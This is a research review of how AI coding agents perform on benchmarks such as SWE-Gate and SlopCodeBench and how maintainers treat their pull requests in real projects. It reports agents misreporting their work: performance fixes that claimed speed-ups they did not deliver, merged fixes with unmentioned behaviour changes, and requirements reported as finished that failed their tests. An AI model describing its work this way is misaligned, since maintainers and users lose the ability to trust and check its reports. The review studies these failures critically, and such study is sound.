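The non-compliant patch shows that a fix can work without meeting the requirement, so the constraint test can change a result. The compliant patch shows that a fix can pass both tests, but not that every good fix will. For example, an error message that said "complex numbers" might be clear enough for a user, but it would fail.

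To reduce this risk, He and colleagues had a language model look for tests that enforce unstated details and then inspected every remaining task by hand. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has a stronger check for nearly half of its tasks, in which the grader must correctly classify alternative, lazy and adversarial patches supplied with the task.

### A third of working repairs broke the requirement

He and colleagues tested four models in the same simple scaffold. The agents received the issue and a plain description of the review requirement but could not see either test.

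| Model | Passed the functional test | Passed both tests | Working repairs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 (75%) | 160 (53%) | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 (67%) | 130 (43%) | 36% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 (62%) | 120 (40%) | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 (9%) | 13 (4%) | 54% |

Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional test, 221 (34%) failed the constraint test. The functional test alone would have overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by 22 points but still ranked the four models correctly.

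Adding the requirement test makes progress look slower in percentage points but faster in relative terms. From GPT-4o-mini to the much newer GPT-5.4-mini, the functional pass rate rose 52 points, while the rate of passing both tests rose 35. The rate of passing both grew about ninefold, against sevenfold for the functional rate, because a larger share of the newer model's working repairs met the requirement. However, the older model's share is based on just 28 working repairs.

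The 34% figure doesn't estimate how often maintainers would reject a working patch. The researchers kept only tasks with a requirement that a natural fix can miss, and many real issues have no such requirement. On the other hand, a real reviewer might raise several objections to one patch, including the kinds that the researchers filtered out. The requirements also came from reviews in other projects, so a pandas maintainer might have merged a patch with the vaguer error message.

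GPT-5.5's working repairs met 31 of 38 requirements about telling a missing value from an empty one, but only 34 of 54 about extending a fix beyond the reported case and 10 of 16 about managing resources, such as closing them after use. A fix confined to the place where the bug appears is likely to miss the last two kinds. These groups are small and overlap, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### How much it helped to state the requirement

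The researchers also ran every task without telling the agents about the review requirement.

| Model | Functional test, not told | Functional test, told | Both tests, not told | Both tests, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

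These rates imply that about 49% of working repairs broke the requirement when the agents didn't know about it, compared with 34% when they did. Stating the requirement therefore prevented only about 30% of violations.

Stating the requirement also seems to have made the bugs harder to fix. GPT-5.4-mini passed the functional test on 30 fewer tasks when it knew the requirement, which cancelled much of the benefit. He and colleagues suggest that an extra requirement makes the repair more complex and may lead an agent away from a simpler fix that works. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

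This is evidence that better prompts alone would not close the gap between passing tests and being mergeable. The agents had a description of the exact requirement the grader would check, and the best agent still broke it in 30% of its working repairs. In a real project, the relevant rule might be one of dozens in a contributing guide, or it might not be written down.

But stating the requirement helped every model. The strongest, GPT-5.5, gained the most, with its success on both tests rising by 11.5 points. Newer models may gain even more. The agents also got no feedback from a reviewer.

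### Agents that extend their own code

Reviewers also object to code that works today but will be hard to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by making agents build on their own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. Each later checkpoint adds requirements, and the agent has to extend its existing code without any record of the earlier conversation.

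In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then searching by the structure of the code, then automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into the whole program would have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The hidden tests only run the program from outside, so the agent can organize the code as it likes.

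Orlanski and colleagues calculate two measures of decay at every checkpoint. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in its most complicated functions. Each function first gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its number of decision points plus one. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

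Suppose a program has one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × 10, or 200. It also has ten small functions, each with 25 lines, a complexity of 4 and a mass of 20. Erosion is then 200/400, or 50%. The agent has to add a feature that needs six more decisions. If it puts them in the large function, adding 44 lines, that function's mass becomes 26 × 12, or 312, and erosion rises to 312/512, or 61%. If it writes two more small functions of the same size instead, erosion falls to 200/440, or 45%.

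SlopCodeBench tested 15 models, instructing them to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines in eight checkpoints. The function handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which a short helper function could have replaced.

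Agents' code averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, though more slowly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents wrote new command-line programs while many of the human projects were large and mature, and because the verbosity measure targets wasteful patterns typical of agents. Neither measure is equivalent to a merge decision, since a maintainer might accept a long function if it is easy to follow.

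Orlanski and colleagues then gave three models a prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as verbose code and over-engineering.

| Model | Erosion, plain → quality prompt | Verbosity, plain → quality prompt | Checkpoints solved, plain → quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% → 42% | 46% → 31% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% → 28% | 33% → 24% | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% → 21% | 32% → 21% | 14.8% → 9.2% |

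With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the human average. The finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code therefore applies to agents that were not asked to write clean code. Prompting worked much better here than in SWE-Gate, perhaps because a general habit such as splitting up long functions is easier to follow than a specific requirement.

With this prompt, the code started out cleaner but usually still got worse at about the same rate as with the plain prompt, although GPT-5.4's improved. GPT-5.5 also solved 11 fewer of the 196 checkpoints. That drop may be exaggerated, because the researchers compared against each model's best run with the plain prompt. A second prompt, which made agents write a plan first, reduced erosion and verbosity less and lowered the share of solved checkpoints by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

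### How all-or-nothing scoring changes the result

A checkpoint in SlopCodeBench counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. One uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint can therefore cause every later checkpoint to fail. GPT-5.5 solved 14.8% of checkpoints by this standard. Without the earlier tests, the figure is 28.1%, and if only the tests of explicitly described behavior count, it is 66.8%.

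The choice of standard can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% on explicitly described behavior, narrowly beating GPT-5.5, but solved only 9.7% of checkpoints by the strict standard.

SWE-CoWork shows the same effect on larger jobs. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 development assignments, each in a different real project. The agent starts with a brief handoff and has to find the other requirements by searching workplace records and questioning 26 simulated colleagues, and some of the evidence conflicts. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the reference solutions average almost 3,000 new lines across 60 files, and that an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

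The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 8 and 7 of the 101 assignments, or about 8% and 7%. The gap of about 55 percentage points for the same work comes entirely from counting whole assignments instead of individual tests.

Failing a minority of requirements can leave most assignments incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, or about eight per assignment if it attempted each assignment once, and 31% of these failed their tests. If it had a 69% chance of getting each requirement right, independently of the others, it would get all eight right in about 5% of assignments (0.69^8). That is close to the 7 assignments it completed. To complete half of the assignments, it would need to get about 92% of requirements right.

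Scattering the requirements also lowered the share of tests passed. Xuan reports that GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests when they received all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra had fallen 37 points short of passing every test, so the scattering accounts for about 16 of those points. But neither model completed any more assignments, so the additional passes must have been mostly in assignments where something else still failed. With so few completed assignments, a small real improvement could have gone unnoticed, but finding the requirements was not the main obstacle to finishing.

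Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always put its first question to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Still, 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement failed because the agent knew the requirement but didn't implement it correctly. SWE-Gate's agents had the same problem with much smaller tasks.

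Scattered requirements hurt some models far more. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues no messages on average, and learned only about 2% of the requirements those colleagues held. How these models would do in a real company is uncertain, because a language model plays the colleagues. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), the simulated colleagues answer questions that supply enough context, which real colleagues might not always do. Real colleagues might also volunteer information.

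All-or-nothing scoring doesn't always produce scores near zero. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes a benchmark of 56 simulated office workdays, each counted as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of them, while 13 of the 18 models tested solved fewer than 20%. These aren't coding tasks, but the result suggests a more reliable model could also complete far more of SWE-CoWork's assignments.

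All-or-nothing scoring is the better measure for deciding whether to merge a patch as it stands, since no maintainer would want a patch that fails a third of its required tests. It is a poor measure of how useful an unfinished patch is. A team would probably divide 3,000 lines into several pull requests and could merge the finished ones. But the 63% doesn't measure finished work either, because the remaining tests may cover the hardest parts, and someone would have to check which of the agent's "finished" requirements are complete.

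A benchmark can report both partial and full credit instead of choosing between them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives partial credit, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, but the paper also reports that on 80 of its 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

### Which review requests can become tests

A test can check anything that a program can trigger and observe, including the wording of an error, the order of results, and whether older code still works after a change. Half of SWE-Gate's tasks involve requirements about errors, and nearly half involve data formats or types.

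Some of the requests that He and colleagues filtered out are also easy to check automatically in other ways. Style checkers catch bad formatting, and FrontierCode already checks agents' own tests automatically. Programs can measure duplication and function length, as in SlopCodeBench, but someone still has to set the acceptable limits.

FrontierCode adapts some of its tests to solutions that use different names or structure. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has an AI agent write tests to fit each submitted solution, following recipes designed by experts. This allows shorter and more natural instructions, but the grade again depends partly on a language model.

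Design is harder to test because its quality often becomes clear only when someone needs to change the code. When the source-code search program only had to handle Python, a badly organized version could pass every test that a well-organized one passed. SlopCodeBench exposes some of these differences by requiring later changes, but a maintainer reviewing a patch usually doesn't know which changes will come next. Tests also can't show whether a comment is helpful, a name is clear or a project should have a feature.

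Even when a requirement is easy to test, someone has to think of it first. Pydantic's reviewer raised the compatibility problem after seeing a patch that caused it. SWE-Gate can check whether an agent repeats a mistake that a reviewer has noticed, but a new patch may contain one that no reviewer has seen.

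## What happens to AI pull requests in real repositories

The maintainers in METR's study made hypothetical decisions about old issues. Coding agents have also opened millions of pull requests in live projects, where people actually decide whether to merge them. But people merge much of this code without review, and close many other pull requests for reasons unrelated to code quality.

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 pull requests by five agents, collected up to August 2025. Researchers mostly use the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). A later version has 2.7 million pull requests, but the part researchers have studied ends in October 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026 were released.

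### Merge rates by agent and task

Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, calculated merge rates for the 33,596 pull requests, counting those still open as not merged. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted merged and rejected pull requests in 489 popular Python projects. The rates in the last column come from those counts.

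| Agent | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | All closed pull requests, Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 92% | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% | 76% |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 68% | 54% |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 43% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 61% | 38% | 42% | 69% |

Every agent's documentation pull requests are merged more often than its features or bug fixes. Performance improvements are merged less often, at rates from 27% for Copilot to 68% for Codex. Documentation may be easier to write, or reviewers may be less strict about it. The ranking of agents also depends on the sample, since Copilot is last in the first three columns but third in the final one.

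Studies differ widely on how much less often projects merge AI pull requests than human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined five busy projects in the first half of 2025 and found merge rates of 41% for agent pull requests, nearly all of them from Devin, and 80% for human ones.

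*On the Use of Agentic Coding* is also relevant to METR's comparison of AI first drafts with finished human work. Of the human pull requests that projects merged, 58.5% were merged as first submitted, which is about 53% of all the human pull requests in the study. A commenter had guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half at first review. However, the people who wrote these pull requests also used Claude Code in the same projects, so they probably knew what the maintainers expected.

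### Who submits and who approves

Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started the agent, and that developer can often merge the code too. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Of the attempts that were merged, the developer who had started the agent merged 81% of those from Codex, 84% of those from Claude Code and 95% of those from Cursor.

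Of 306 fixes that developers merged for their own agents, they merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves, merged a Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it. But the code never recorded which sound the stored data belonged to, so for decoded audio it recalculated the data every time.

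Developers can also throw away an agent's bad attempts before opening a pull request, and those attempts never enter the data. Codex's high merge rate is therefore weak evidence that it writes better code than Copilot.

Merge rights also explain much of the gap between agents and people in the five busy projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones. Without approval, they merged only 12% of the agents' pull requests but 61% of the human ones, and 88% of those human merges were by the pull request's own author. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the merge rate is 39% for agents and 35% for people.

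The same change can have different outcomes. In crewAI, a Python project for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

A project's history of merging agent pull requests predicted whether it would accept a performance fix better than anything Qi and colleagues measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Fixes with tests were accepted no more often than fixes without them.

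Selection can also create a false trend. Nearly all the performance fixes from January to April 2025 came from Devin, so the rise in their merge rate from near zero in those months to between 53% and 69% in every later month isn't good evidence of sudden progress. A single project can distort the totals too. One project supplied 39% of the 19,403 AIDev pull requests assembled for *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

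### Why projects close pull requests without merging them

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examines why projects reject bug fixes written by AI agents. In AIDev's popular repositories, projects had rejected 1,497, or 46%, of the bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Two of the researchers read the discussion of each fix in a random sample of 306 rejected ones and chose a reason for the rejection. The third settled the 93 cases where they disagreed. They found 14 reasons, in four groups.

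| Group | Reasons and number of pull requests | Share of the 306 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | inactivity (53), replaced by another solution (18), low priority (3), changed architecture (1), opened only as a test (1) | 24.8% |
| Implementation | incorrect fix (17), wrong approach (8), misunderstood requirements (2), incomplete fix (2), wrong repository (2) | 10.1% |
| Agent's provider | agent failed or became unreachable (23), rate limit (3) | 8.5% |
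| Technical | failed CI (21), broke existing behavior (1) | 7.2% |
| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |

Incorrect or incomplete code accounts for only 6.2% of the rejections, failed CI for 6.9%, and abandoned work for 17.3%. Only three pull requests (1%) were closed because the fix was low priority, though Abujadallah and colleagues advise developers not to use agents for such fixes.

Abandoned pull requests may be weak evidence of what maintainers wanted. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. Qi and colleagues found 37 performance fixes that Devin had closed this way, and no person had written anything on 26 of them.

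Other studies found the agent at fault more often than in Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, where the implementation and technical groups together make up about 17%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 35.7% of 353 rejections to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to workflow causes, with the rest unexplained. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 18.1% of unmerged fixes failed tests and another 15.3% were wrong or incomplete.

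An unexplained rejection may still be justified. Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement. Only six delivered at least half the claimed gain, or a clear speed-up where the description gave no figure. Thirteen delivered no real improvement. The exact numbers are uncertain because an AI agent ran the measurements and had to invent its own workload for 16 of the fixes.

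The merge rate in real projects can't replace METR's estimate of how many patches are mergeable, because so many rejections have nothing to do with the code. Unreviewed merges raise the rate, and abandoned pull requests lower it.

### Problems in merged code

According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), only 39.7% of agents' pull requests in AIDev's popular projects received a review or comment from another account, so some bad code is likely to be merged. Even reviewed code can have faults, as Cognition found when it wrote stricter reference solutions for FrontierCode.

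Qi and colleagues also re-ran 30 merged performance fixes. Eighteen improved performance and matched any figure they claimed, three fell short of their claims, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. For example, one fix made a search in a Java library faster, but the search could no longer find an item if the items had been added in descending order. The project later fixed this. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation, which may have made failures look more common than they are.

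In a wider study, *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) checked whether merged pull requests needed repairs within 30 days. They looked for later bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files, then used a language model to classify whether each fix repaired the earlier change. About 90% of the positive classifications that a researcher checked were correct. Repairs were needed for 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

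Merged AI code therefore seems to need repairs more often, but this method found no need for repairs in well over 90% of it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. The two studies used different projects and definitions of a bug, so it isn't clear whether agents' merged code is more faulty than humans'.

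### More redundancy, friendlier reviews

Some faults never lead to a bug report. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tested whether agents rewrite functions that a project already has. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists even if their code differs. They scored each pull request by the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any existing function in the project. They excluded functions that a developer had only moved or renamed.

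Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and human ones 0.153. Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' code were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted. They conclude that plausible-looking AI code makes reviewers less careful, so duplicated code builds up unnoticed.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in one project, crewAI, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether they included only merged ones. In the first half of 2025, people other than the author approved only 31 of the 283 agent pull requests that Qi and colleagues examined in crewAI, so much of the redundant code may never have entered the project. Huang and colleagues also don't explain how they scored pull requests that add no functions. If those count as zero,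 agents could get higher redundancy scores just by adding functions more often.

Humans may not have written all the friendly comments either. Huang and colleagues removed comments from bot accounts, but that filter could miss reviews that AI agents wrote and a maintainer's account posted. Of those 283 pull requests, 220 have such a review.

Reviewers do sometimes catch redundant code. In GitButler, a tool for managing code changes, Copilot added a service that stored users' names and email addresses so that the program wouldn't keep looking them up. The pull request changed 188 lines in five files. A maintainer closed it within 90 minutes because the project already had a system that could store such data.

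### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best evidence that merging more AI code doesn't have to cause obvious damage comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The researchers attribute a rise of at least about 1.5 times to AI.

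Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused a problem, so reverts should have become more common if the company had been merging much worse code. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

Human review changed much more. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests merged at the end of the study had therefore passed a weaker check than those merged at the start.

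Counting reverts also misses many faulty changes, because developers often repair a change with a new one instead of undoing it, as in the 3.7% of cases that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. At this company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. The study by He and colleagues had no bug reports to show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new AI code. It found no significant difference between the numbers of bug fixes and new features that developers opened in the two weeks after merging AI code. But it counted only fixes by the original author, and couldn't determine whether they touched the same files as the AI code.

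People revert a change only for faults they notice, and with fewer human reviews, they may notice fewer. Redundant or confusing code is rarely reverted, since it works. The company's pull requests also roughly tripled as its staff grew, so even an unchanged revert rate would mean about three times as many reverts. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

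### Will review standards change?

Maintainers developed their standards for code that people read and edit. If agents do most of the reading and editing in future, long functions and repeated code may matter less, and a patch that a maintainer rejects today might be acceptable then.

Agents already do much of the maintenance on their own code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when an agent's merged pull request was later repaired, the same agent opened the repair 69.6% of the time and a person did 27.4% of the time. Agents also wrote every commit (saved set of changes) in about three-quarters of the repairs they opened.

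Human scrutiny is also declining outside the company that He and colleagues studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traceable AI use than on pull requests in early 2024. That rate fell by 54% on other pull requests, so reviewers were commenting less on code in general, although some of those pull requests may have contained AI code that the researchers couldn't detect. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as in early 2024.

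At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so reviewers may have written fewer comments because they had less time. The decline in review therefore doesn't prove that the old standards were unnecessary.

Clear, consistent code should also help agents, which have to find the relevant code and understand it. If a project has two copies of a function, an agent, like a person, can fix one and miss the other. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, a study of 465 agent pull requests, reports that a measure of code maintainability predicts how many tokens an AI reviewer uses. Code quality would then affect costs even if no person read the code.

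There is less evidence that cleaner code makes agents more successful. In SlopCodeBench, telling agents to write cleaner code did not help them solve more checkpoints, but the programs were small and new, and the instructions may have distracted the agents. A better test would give agents the same new task in a tidy and an untidy version of a large project.

Users need a program to give correct results and keep working with their existing files, whoever maintains the code. Standards for naming and comment style could change if people stop reading the code. For now, many developers want stricter rules for AI pull requests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners with code review experience, the respondents' proposals included limits on where contributors may use AI, more evidence for risky changes, and controls on how many pull requests can enter the review queue.
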